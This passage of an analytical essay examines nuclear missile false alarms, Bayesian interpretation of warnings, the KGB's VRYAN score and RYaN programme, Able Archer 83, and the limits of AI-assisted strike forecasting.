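A strategic forecast still matters after an alarm has sounded because it affects how leaders interpret the alarm, which may be false. Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate, that warning satellites recognise a launch by comparing the heat they detect with the heat of earlier launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat, so engineers face the trade-off that Schelling described, in which a looser match means fewer missed launches but more false alarms.

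The Americans made their warning system sensitive and relied on people to sort its detections. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences about detections that might threaten North America, on top of 3,703 routine ones. Four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers and starts measures to protect the forces. The next level, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president, but nobody had convened one as of October 1980.

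Bayes' rule combines the strength of an alarm with the base rate, here the chance of an attack that day before the alarm sounded. Take a sensor that catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. If p is the chance of an attack that day, the chance that an alarm is real is

0.99p ÷ (0.99p + 0.001(1 − p)).

Suppose a sensor catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of days without one. If the forecast chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, a million such days would include about one attack, which the sensor would almost certainly catch, and about 1,000 false alarms. Any given alarm would then have about a 0.1 percent chance of being real. If the forecast is 1 percent, 10,000 such days would include 100 attacks, of which the sensor would catch 99, and about 10 false alarms, so an alarm would be about 91 percent likely to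 be real. If the forecast is 10 percent, that figure rises to about 99 percent. The difference comes entirely from the forecast, because the sensor is the same in all three cases.

A second sensor helps, but how much also depends on the forecast. This table assumes the second sensor is as good as the first and that their errors are independent.

| Chance of attack that day, before any alarm | After one alarm | If the second sensor reports nothing | If the second sensor also reports an attack |
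|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.001% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% | 9% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 99% | 52% | 99.999% |

On an ordinary day, leaders can dismiss an alarm if radar detects nothing. But leaders who already put the risk of an attack that day at 10 percent would still put it at 52 percent after an alarm that radar failed to confirm. In the main example of the previous section, a leader needed 80 percent confidence before striking. A single alarm from this sensor would raise a leader's estimate from about 0.4 percent to that level.

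Forecasts rarely cover a single day, so an adviser could easily mistake a yearly probability for a daily one. If every day carries the same risk, a 10 percent chance of attack within a year is only about 0.03 percent a day. At that daily risk, an alarm implies a 22 percent chance of attack. An adviser who used 10 percent as the daily risk would get 99 percent.

The example also understates the false-alarm rate. Four threat assessment conferences in 18 months is one every 137 days, about seven times the rate in the example. At that rate, an alarm on a day with a 1 percent risk of attack implies a 58 percent chance of attack rather than 91 percent. False alarms are probably even more common in a crisis, when both sides are moving forces.

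### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined one of those four conferences by telephone at four in the morning on 3 October 1979. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, called it a "very chilling experience". A West Coast radar had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land in the sea off Oregon. As NORAD repeated its confidence in the report, Odom wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact passed. He noted afterwards that he could have put the president on the line at once, but that the data were too uncertain for anyone to make a confident decision.

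Hart and Goldwater later blamed a rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, had found that explanation less and less probable and added that the software should have been able to tell a falling object from a missile.

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a massive Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live screens, showing more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Carter in a report that Odom (1979) forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm*. Within about a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that the satellites and radars showed nothing. Brown wrote that it took under six minutes to reach a firm verdict, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.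 Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off in response, though the president was not aboard.

Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the Soviet Union had fired real missiles from the Kuril Islands in March 1980, and that one missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. After five minutes of tracking, officers could see that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory.

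Brown described three more alarms in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). One, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and then 200. Within two minutes SAC had told bomber crews to start their engines, its standard precaution even when the data were ambiguous. The Pentagon's screens showed nothing for 12 minutes, then 200 missiles, and then 220 that had supposedly landed. Officers had suspected a fault from the start because the sensors had detected no missiles, but SAC did not stand down until 33 minutes had passed.

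Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent chip that put 2s where NORAD's routine messages should have had zeros. They installed a software change to detect the fault if it happened again. When it recurred on 6 June, the new software did not immediately detect it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

One of these alarms nearly reached Carter. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reproduces the account of Robert Gates, a White House aide at the time, who heard the story from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski to report some 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he held off calling him until he had confirmation. He did not wake his wife because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang again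 to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

The Archive dates the call to November 1979, but 3 June 1980 fits the evidence better. Blair, who also heard the story from Brzezinski, attributes the alarm to a defective chip and gives the first number as 220. A chip that turned zeros into 2s would produce figures like 220 and 2,200, and the June 1980 alarm did come in the middle of the night.

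Officials found all this fairly reassuring. Brown told Carter in 1979 that the system corrected errors before they spread dangerously, and Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war. The political scientist Scott Sagan disagreed in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He argued that by blaming a chip or a tape, officials avoided asking why the organisation had let one small fault set off alerts across the command system. Before November 1979 NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing but could not get the money. Sagan also found an earlier false alarm from 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. They had been running a test tape when a satellite came over the horizon.

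Sagan thought that the alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Probability theory supports him, because an unconfirmed alarm is much harder to dismiss when leaders already expect an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes the operators' scepticism in November 1979 to low tension. By June 1980 Soviet troops were in Afghanistan and relations were far worse, yet officers still recognised the alarms as false within minutes. This counts somewhat against Sagan, although there was still no direct confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

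In *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), Blair argued that once launching under attack became part of war planning in the late 1970s, safeguards weakened, including the need to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already landed. In his view, the short time the plan leaves to disprove an alarm is a greater danger than the frequency of alarms. The formal alert on 3 June lasted longer than a missile would take to arrive from Russia.

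### Petrov in 1983 and the Norwegian rocket in 1995

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, when Soviet leaders seriously feared a surprise attack, computers in a bunker near Moscow reported an American missile on its way and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. His training had taught him that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new satellites. Ground radars had detected nothing, but they couldn't detect a missile until it rose above the horizon. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he was sure only after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened. Investigators blamed the false alarm on a rare alignment of sunlight, high clouds and the satellites' orbits.

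Bayes' rule supports Petrov's argument about the number of missiles. If only 1 real attack in 100 would open with five missiles, and false alarms are usually small, his alarm was about a hundred times weaker as evidence than one showing a mass launch. If the chance of attack was 10 percent before the alarm, the sensor in the example would then raise it to 52 percent instead of 99. But the argument depends on knowing how the enemy would attack, and it would have failed if the enemy had opened with a few missiles aimed at the leadership.

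On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a single rocket rising from Norway and thought it resembled an American Trident missile, which might explode high above Russia to blind the radars before a larger attack. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. In *Scientific American* in 1997, Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel wrote that the alarm activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. By their account, officers took about eight minutes to establish that the rocket was heading out to sea, which left only a few minutes before the deadline for a response.

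Specialists dispute how dangerous these incidents were. Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues (2022) use both as case studies in *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* and acknowledge a long debate over which such events count as close calls. Relations between Moscow and Washington were fairly good in 1995, so Russian officers had less reason to expect an attack than Petrov's superiors did. In the longer incidents in both countries, a second source of data, a few more minutes of tracking, or the absence of any explosion finally removed the doubt.

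### Would AI buy time?

In Blair's timeline, software could mainly shorten the three minutes between the first satellite detection and the first confidence report. If that assessment were instant and everything else took as long as before, the president would have ten minutes instead of seven between the briefing and the deadline. All three extra minutes would come before the radars report, because software cannot make a missile rise above a radar's horizon any sooner. The extra time would help officers get advisers on the line, but the president would have no more time with both satellite and radar evidence.

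AI may do more good by removing false alarms. Agahi describes software that would compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or scan sensor readings for patterns that suggest a faulty instrument. A similar check on NORAD's messages might have helped in June 1980, when the false missile counts consisted largely of 2s and zeros.

Leaders might not keep the time they gained. Blair reported in 2018 that STRATCOM had begun starting the process earlier, sometimes before a missile had even left the ground, and that presidents had several times received word of a threat that was still ambiguous. By his account, none of the Cold War alarms had reached a president. The extra time comes with weaker evidence, as it would with the early flags that Correll hopes for. Agahi sees a warning in the 2026 war with Iran, in which AI greatly shortened American targeting. She cites a strike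 on a school in Minab that killed more than 150 people as an example of the danger of relying on assessments without adequately checking the underlying intelligence.

The optimists' case is stronger for missile warning than for targeting. A president gains nothing by giving an order at minute 14 that could wait until minute 17, unless he fears that a warhead will cut him off from his forces before then. Chambers and colleagues treat that fear as a real source of pressure in a large-scale attack. Where command systems are well protected, though, leaders are more likely to use any minutes saved to check the warning.

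Performance on rare events is harder to measure. Warning crews have thousands of examples of events that were not attacks and none of a nuclear missile attack on the United States, so a figure such as "catches 99 percent of attacks" can come only from simulation. Testers can measure the false-alarm rate, but it takes years. They would need about 3,000 days, or more than eight years, without a false alarm to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 day in 1,000, and a major software update would restart the count. The June 1980 fix is a small example of the difficulty with rare events, because it failed even though engineers had written it for a fault they had seen three days earlier.

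AI that merges sensor data would also operate close to the stage of the warning system where the worst American errors arose. In November 1979 and June 1980, the sensors worked properly, but the computers that processed and passed on their readings showed false attacks. Officers caught the errors because they could compare the processed picture with direct reports from the satellites and radars. If a merged display replaced those separate reports, it would be much harder to notice that a radar had detected no attack.

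The confidence scores that the Pentagon wants attached to such alerts could also mislead a president. A score of 91 percent might describe the sensor data alone, or it might already include a forecast that put the day's risk at 1 percent. A president who wrongly assumed the score reflected only the sensor data would count the forecast twice and become far more certain of an attack than the evidence allowed.

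## The KGB's computer model of the risk of an American first strike

In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began using a computer model to help form the expectations that Soviet leaders would bring to an alarm. The model was called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It compared the overall strength of the Soviet Union with that of the United States, so that Soviet leaders would know when their country had become weak enough to tempt an American first strike. VRYAN is the closest historical precedent for software that shapes what the leaders of a nuclear power believe about when an attack will come.

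Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board, an independent panel, read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The government kept the report secret until 2015, then released it with many passages blacked out.

### A score for Soviet strength

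According to the board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and put it into service in 1979. The KGB had told the Politburo, the small committee that ruled the Soviet Union, that it could no longer assess the country's balance with the United States without such a model. The database held 40,000 elements, each with its own weight. The board never saw them, but understood that they covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

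The model fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it. Its experts believed a score of 60 would keep the Soviet Union safe from a first strike and 70 would leave a comfortable margin. They treated 40 as the critical threshold. Some in the KGB at first expected technological progress to raise the score, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45. Reports based on the model went to the Politburo every month.

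### From a score to a deadline

A score of 45 contains neither a probability nor a date, so it is not a forecast. The KGB's analysts interpreted it by assuming that the United States "might be inclined to launch an attack" once it had decisive superiority, according to a 1988 American intelligence estimate that the board quotes.

With that premise, a low score meant a danger of attack, and a falling score indicated roughly when the danger would arise. A score of 45 would reach the threshold of 40 in 20 months if it fell by three points a year, or in five years if it fell by one. A leader who accepted the premise and the threshold could therefore infer a deadline from the trend in relative strength, even if no spy had reported any American plan to attack. The deadline would also have been very sensitive to errors in the 40,000 weights, which somebody had to choose. If those choices made a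 score of 45 five points too high, the Soviet Union had already reached the threshold.

The premise that a large American lead would invite a first strike was doubtful even at the time. The United States had held a much larger nuclear lead in the early 1950s and had not attacked. The score was also a poor measure of the incentive to strike, which depends mainly on how many Soviet weapons would survive to retaliate. A fall in Soviet currency reserves could lower the score even if the number of missiles stayed the same.

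The board cites American simulations that tried to approximate the model. They suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed to achieve their wartime objectives. A Soviet planner with a list of targets would have seen this as a disaster, but the roughly 1,500 warheads that remained deliverable would have given any American president an overwhelming reason not to attack.

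The board reports that if the score had dropped below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would have told the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. In the legible part of the next sentence, which is partly redacted, the board writes that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack "within a few weeks" of the score falling below 40. The redaction might cover the source's identity or a statement that the source was guessing.

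There are good reasons to doubt that this was Soviet policy. The board adds that the model apparently had no connection to military operational plans, and that the board knew of no evidence that the Politburo had ever made contingency plans based on the scores. The sentence is best treated as a claim of unknown origin. Such a strike would also have been closer to preventive war than to pre-emption, because a low score does not indicate that the other side is about to fire.

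### Eight minutes from West Germany

The model tracked changes over years, but Soviet leaders also worried about how few minutes of warning they would have before an attack. The board estimates that before the early 1980s, Soviet radars could give about 13 minutes' warning of missiles from American silos and 5 to 15 minutes' warning of missiles from submarines. The Soviet Union then completed new long-range radars in 1981 and full satellite coverage of the American missile fields in 1983. These raised the warning time to about 30 minutes for silo missiles and a little over 15 for submarine missiles aimed at Moscow.

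Late in 1983, NATO began to deploy the Pershing II, an American ballistic missile, in West Germany. The Soviets calculated that it cut the warning of a first strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. The board thought that even in most other attacks, Soviet leaders might have no more than ten minutes to confer, agree and issue orders. No Soviet bombers stood on runway alert and most of the missile submarines were normally in port, so retaliation depended heavily on silo missiles, which the Soviets would have to launch before American warheads hit them.

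The Pershing II could not reach Moscow from its planned sites. It had a range of 1,800 kilometres, but Warsaw Pact sources credited it with 2,500. With the correct range, Moscow's shortest warning would have been about 15 minutes, for a missile launched from a submarine. The error roughly halved the warning that Soviet leaders thought they would have, to eight minutes. Their analysts may have overstated the range deliberately, since a cautious planner assumes that an enemy missile is better than advertised. But a leader who saw only the eight-minute estimate could not have known how much of the danger came from that caution.

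### The search for signs of an attack

If an attack might arrive in eight minutes, the KGB needed to learn of it while NATO was still deciding. It already had a programme for this purpose, Operation RYaN (also called VRYAN, with the initial for "surprise"). In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the United States was actively preparing for war and might strike first. He ordered the KGB to work with Soviet military intelligence to find signs of an attack. The first instructions went to KGB stations abroad that November.

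Fischer (1997), in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study published by the CIA, links the programme to the KGB's computer. Early in 1981 the KGB used software to prepare an estimate of world trends and concluded that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. Fischer describes the estimate as "more of a long-range forecast than a storm warning", yet the Politburo responded as if the danger were immediate. He concedes that it is unclear exactly what triggered the programme. American ships and aircraft had begun secret probes near Soviet borders that February, and these may have alarmed Moscow more than the estimate did.

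In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its stations in NATO countries a permanent order to look for signs that NATO was preparing a nuclear first strike. Headquarters estimated that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision and the strike. It also required a report every two weeks, even when there was nothing new. If NATO had made its decision the day after a routine report, the missiles could have landed before the next one was due, so the system relied on officers to recognise an emergency and report it at once.

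The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists the signs that Warsaw Pact intelligence services were monitoring. They included unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials abruptly leaving dinners, large blood drives, museums evacuating their collections and farmers slaughtering large numbers of livestock. A report of a blood drive is weak evidence of a coming attack, because hospitals also hold them in peacetime, though some of these signs would be striking if they happened together.

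The board describes a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which worried leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more worried. The political officers at the London station did not believe that an attack was close, but they sent whatever they could find. In March 1984 headquarters praised the station for its report on a local campaign for blood donors. That month the station also reported a cruise-missile exercise in a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". It had taken the story from a British newspaper, but readers in Moscow could not easily tell, because KGB field reports customarily left out their specific sources.

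### A research project or a working system?

The historian Simon Miles disputes the importance of RYaN. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he used documents from East German, Czechoslovak and other archives to show that officials in 1983 treated RYaN as a long-term research project on using computers in intelligence analysis. It belonged to a KGB research institute rather than an operational department. That October, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told his East German allies that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken".

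The allies argued about which signs to include and did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. Many officials distrusted the idea. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time". Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official in Moscow, noted in 1985 that American warning computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and thought his government should be equally sceptical of a Soviet system. Miles concludes that nobody would have trusted RYaN enough in 1983 to start a war because of it.

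He and the board seem for the most part to be describing two different things that shared a name.

| | Force-balance model | Indicator programme |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the Soviet Union weak enough to tempt an attack? | Is NATO preparing to attack now? |
| Material | 40,000 weighted elements | Observations by intelligence officers, with a final list of 292 indicators in 1986 |
| Start | In service from 1979 | First instructions to KGB stations in November 1981 |
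| Product | A score, with monthly reports to the Politburo | Reports from each station, every two weeks from 1983 |
| Main evidence | Informants whose names remain secret | KGB orders, allied archives and a defector's testimony |

The board encouraged the confusion by using "VRYAN" for both the computer model and the indicator programme. Miles's documents concern the indicator programme and are convincing evidence that its software was unfinished in 1983. But he does not discuss the 100-point scale, and an unfinished indicator system does not rule out an older model that already produced scores. His evidence comes largely from allied services because the KGB's archives have never been generally open to scholars. The KGB also had little reason to share evidence of Soviet decline with its allies.

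The evidence for the force-balance model has different gaps. The board never saw the model's data, and important information about the model reached American analysts only in 1987. The 1988 estimate called the reporting reliable and consistent, though incomplete. Until a KGB document describing the scores is found, the details deserve less confidence than their precision suggests.

The indicator programme could affect people before anyone finished the software. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer describe RYaN as a joint effort by the KGB and East German intelligence to develop a warning system between 1981 and 1989. The Wilson Center Digital Archive, which holds translations of the East German documents, describes a worldwide intelligence network that the KGB operated from 1981. Both descriptions can be correct, since officers could send reports while researchers were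 still deciding how a computer should process them. Fischer cites the memoir of Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer in Washington, who wrote that information from the programme went into the Politburo's daily briefing books.

### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Many writers have claimed that Soviet leaders thought it was cover for a real attack and came close to striking first.

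The board found that parts of the Soviet military reacted in ways previously seen only in real crises. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. The Soviet air force suspended nearly all flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but found it hard to gauge how much. Leonard Perroots, the American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, had advised against raising American readiness in response. The board considered this a lucky decision because he made it without knowing how frightened the Soviets might be.

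Miles argues that the worry never reached the Soviet leadership. An East German military briefing accurately described the exercise's scenario in advance and explained that it did not reflect NATO's actual view of the international situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence gave the exercise little more than a page in its report. The Politburo met on 15 and 24 November and spent most of its time on domestic business. Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was too ill to attend, and his security staff recalled no emergency visits to his bedside. Soviet officers were also monitoring NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order.

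The Politburo's agenda is strong but not conclusive evidence. According to the board, only a few members discussed security, and in an emergency the Soviet leader might have ordered a launch on his own. Miles replies that several of the people Andropov would have consulted, or their close colleagues, later denied any such scare.

Some of Miles's other arguments are weaker. He writes that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons, and that ending it then would have made no sense if Moscow feared a real strike. But according to the board, flights were suspended until the 10th and the alert ended by the 11th, the last day of the exercise.

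Miles also doubts a story told by Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. Gordievsky remembered an urgent telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November reporting an alert at American bases. No copy has turned up in the archives, and KGB officers then in Washington did not recall it. But according to the board, Moscow sent the telegram to stations in Western Europe, so the officers in Washington might never have seen it.

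Sergei Akhromeyev, a top officer on the Soviet General Staff and one of Miles's most senior witnesses, said in 1991 that Moscow had not considered war imminent. But the board cites a report that Akhromeyev himself called war "imminent" in 1984 and compared the situation to the weeks before Germany invaded in 1941. Memories recorded years later are poor evidence of how frightened people were, whichever side of the debate those memories support.

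Researchers were already arguing about the same evidence before Miles wrote. In *Survival*'s *War Scare* (2017), an exchange of letters, Nate Jones of the National Security Archive quoted a British document referring to "an unprecedented Soviet reaction" and suggested that the passages still secret might reveal an even greater danger. Gordon Barrass, a former member of the British committee that had assessed the episode, replied that the redactions mostly protected sources and that the full British report would not support Jones's suggestion. Barrass also pointed out that the Soviet General Staff expected a surprise attack to begin with Pershing II missiles, and none were operational until December.

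Both sides have cited Rainer Rupp, East Germany's best-placed spy at NATO headquarters. Miles relies on Rupp's report that NATO showed no sign of preparing for war. Jones notes that Rupp later described the Soviets as "completely convinced" that the exercise was cover for an attack. Rupp was in Brussels, so he was a much better witness to what NATO was doing than to what Moscow believed.

In *Article Review 1024*, Torigian (2021) accepts Miles's account but questions whether Able Archer was a good test of stability. NATO held similar exercises every year, and Warsaw Pact officers knew what to expect from this one, so their calm is weak evidence of how they would have behaved in a real confrontation. Torigian thinks Petrov's false alarm, six weeks earlier, may be more informative.

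The evidence favours Miles on the central question. Some Soviet forces took unusual precautions, but there is no good evidence that the country's leaders considered a first strike that week. The best examples of the reporting cycle cannot explain the alert either, because the London station's newspaper cable and the praise for its blood-donor report both date from four months later.

### What Soviet leaders made of the score

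The board admitted that the model's influence on the Politburo was "not clear". Its evidence that the scores mattered is circumstantial. Almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers, and the board suspected that they would find a number more credible than a vague judgement about a confusing balance of power. The 1988 estimate said only that the results might have contributed to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

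In May 1981 Andropov told KGB officers that an American first strike was possible. But that July he told the head of East Germany's secret police that the United States, though preparing for war, was "not willing to start a war", according to a record that Miles found in the East German archives. He thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to "declare checkmate" without fighting.

This second view drops the premise of the KGB's model and assumes instead that superiority leads to blackmail. A leader who held it would see a score of 45 and worry about the next negotiation, but he would have no reason to expect an attack and so no reason to fire first. Because the same score could support either conclusion, it is hard to infer what the Politburo believed from the fact that it received the reports.

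Soviet military preparations suggest at least some of the fear was real. Before 1980 the navy required submarines on duty to be able to launch their missiles within four hours. By October 1980 they could do it in three hours, and by 1985 in 20 minutes. In March 1984 the Politburo decided to keep army trucks and soldiers away from the harvest, for the first time since 1968, so they would be ready for combat. American intelligence estimates that year dismissed the talk of war as propaganda, but propaganda alone would hardly justify such costly measures. The board later criticised the estimates for overconfidence.

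But Soviet leaders had many reasons besides the computer model to fear an American attack. They remembered the German surprise attack of 1941, and the United States was building more accurate missiles. Fischer describes a fleet of 83 American and allied ships that evaded Soviet surveillance on its way to the Norwegian Sea in 1981. Nobody can now separate the effect of the model's monthly scores from the effect of events like these.

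If the board's informants were right, a nuclear power built a tool of this kind and gave its leaders regular reports from it. That doesn't prove the tool brought the world close to war. It also doesn't show what Soviet leaders would have done if the score had fallen to 40, since the lowest score on record is 45.

The timing is evidence against the model having strongly influenced Soviet leaders. The score of 45 dates from 1984, and if it had governed what they believed, they should have been growing more afraid. Instead, the fear began to fade that year. By the middle of 1984, KGB officers in London and Moscow sensed that headquarters was losing interest in signs of a surprise attack, and in November the Soviet leadership agreed to resume arms talks. When the acting head of the London station tried to discuss the programme with a friend at headquarters in January 1985, the friend answered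 with "a strong Russian expletive". By then the expected attack had not come, and two of the senior figures most worried about one were no longer in office. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov had lost his post as chief of the General Staff, and the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, had died.

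## How forecasts can make an attack look imminent or inevitable

Unlike the KGB's score, a modern forecast gives a probability and a time period, so events can provide evidence against it. But during a briefing, leaders can still easily misread "an 80 percent chance of attack within four days" as "they are about to attack" or "they will attack whatever we do", though neither follows from the forecast.

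### From indicators to a briefing slide

A forecast of an attack starts from indicators such as fuel convoys, cancelled leave and new field hospitals. A model compares the pattern of indicators with past cases and estimates a probability. Somebody also has to choose a horizon, the period the probability covers. Staff officers then put the result on a slide, map or chart, often beside several other forecasts.

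Each step in producing a forecast discards information. For example, a model may receive only a count of convoys, though convoys precede exercises as well as attacks. The model also has few past attacks to learn from. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) says that most collections of conflict data hold a few dozen data points, when a good model would ideally have tens of thousands of cases. The paper contrasts this with weather forecasting, where forecasters can learn about rare events from common ones because even a cyclone is an extension of an ordinary storm. A nuclear attack may have much less in common with the coups and border clashes that fill conflict databases.

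The period a forecast covers is easy to miss on a briefing slide. Balakrishnan and colleagues sort existing tools by this period: political instability scores cover years, forecasts of how an expected event such as an election will turn out cover months, and predictions of where something will happen cover days or weeks. A minister who sees all of these on one screen may think that a country coloured red for its two-year risk is dangerous this week.

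A leader who hears that an attack is likely will want to know how soon, but forecasts are least reliable about timing. In April 2025, Balakrishnan and colleagues found no AI system that could consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints, and some of the specialists they interviewed doubted that any would ever identify the moment a conflict breaks out. Tollast (2023) reported in *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?* that researchers had become much better at predicting where conflict would erupt than when.

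### What "80 percent within four days" implies

The hazard rate is the chance that an event occurs in the next short interval, given that it has not occurred yet. Suppose that it is constant, so that an attack is no more likely at one hour than at another. A forecast of 80 percent within four days leaves a 20 percent chance of four quiet days. If d is the chance of an attack on any one day, then

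(1 − d)⁴ = 0.2, which gives d ≈ 33%.

If a forecast gives an 80 percent chance of an attack within four days, and the risk is constant over that time, the chance of an attack in the first hour is 1 − 0.2^(1/96), or about 1.7 percent. A leader who hears "80 percent" and prepares for an attack within hours may be treating the probability for all four days as the probability for tonight.

This difference affects whether a leader should wait. In the earlier example, striking first meant a loss of 80 and being struck meant a loss of 100. A leader who was 95 percent sure of an attack did better to wait an hour for decisive information unless the attack had more than a 21 percent chance of arriving in that hour. If a forecast gives a 95 percent chance of attack within four days and the hazard is constant, that chance is about 3 percent, so waiting is better.

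But the hazard may change over time, and the headline number doesn't show how. These three crises all fit the same forecast.

| How the 80 percent is spread | Chance in the first hour | Chance on the first day | Chance on the fourth day, if the first three are quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1.7% | 33% | 33% |
| 20 percent on each day | 0.8% | 20% | 50% |
| All on the fourth day, when an ultimatum expires | 0% | 0% | 80% |

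Charts that follow a forecast over time can also mislead. If a forecast gives an 80 percent chance of attack before a fixed deadline four days away, and the hazard is constant, the figure should fall to 70, 55 and then 33 percent as each day passes without an attack. That fall is not evidence that the enemy's intentions have changed. If the figure instead stays at 80 percent until the last day, the underlying hazard has quadrupled. With a rolling deadline, where the forecast always covers the next four days, a flat line means the hazard has not changed. A reader who doesn't know which kind of deadline the chart uses can mistake growing danger for stability, or the reverse.

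### When the forecast depends on what the leader does

Forecasters often assume that present policies will continue, since they can't know what their own government will decide. An 80 percent forecast made this way gives the chance of an attack if nobody changes course. If withdrawing a missile battery from the border would cut that chance to 20 percent, the leader could still lower the risk by 60 percentage points. An attack would be inevitable only if its probability stayed close to 100 percent under every policy open to the leader, and a briefing that gives only one number can't show whether it would.

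Some forecasts average over what the government might do. If analysts put the chance of an attack at 80 percent without a withdrawal and 20 percent with one, and think a withdrawal is as likely as not, they will report 50 percent. A leader who has ruled out withdrawal should instead act on the 80 percent figure, and one who has already ordered it should act on the 20 percent figure.

AI systems could easily supply such pairs of numbers. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that several forecasting companies already sell conditional forecasts, which estimate the chance of one event if another happens. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The specialists Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement and thought the systems still trailed the best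 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a leader about what causes attacks. Governments tend to raise their nuclear alert level when they already fear an attack, so attacks could be more common after alerts even if alerts helped to prevent them. One remedy Alexander describes is to forecast the risk of attack under every combination of the other relevant circumstances and compare cases that differ only in the policy, in this case the alert level. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which software can handle easily but a committee can't. No study has yet measured how well this works. Researchers at the institute are trying it in Freeciv, a computer strategy game they can replay from a saved position with one thing changed.

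### Why nobody can check a forecast of nuclear war

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give an 80 percent chance happen about 80 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, such as the hundreds a weather forecaster collects in a year.

No nuclear war has happened in the 77 years since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power. The chance of such a record would have been about 46 percent if the risk had been 1 percent every year, and about 93 percent if it had been 0.1 percent. The lower risk is a tenth of the higher one, but it makes the record only about twice as likely. Short-term forecasts are even harder to check. Testing a forecaster's "80 percent within four days" would take dozens of crises in which they had made the same forecast, and there have not been dozens of crises that grave.

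Researchers therefore judge forecasters on easier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 contest in which 169 people forecast long-term dangers, including nuclear war. By mid-2025 the institute could score them on 38 near-term questions, and superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. But accuracy on near-term questions may not predict accuracy on the rare catastrophe that a president cares about.

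Even a well-calibrated forecaster may give no warning of a nuclear attack. Someone who gave the same tiny probability of attack every morning might be perfectly calibrated over centuries, but that probability would be no higher on the day an attack came.

### How good forecasters are in 2026

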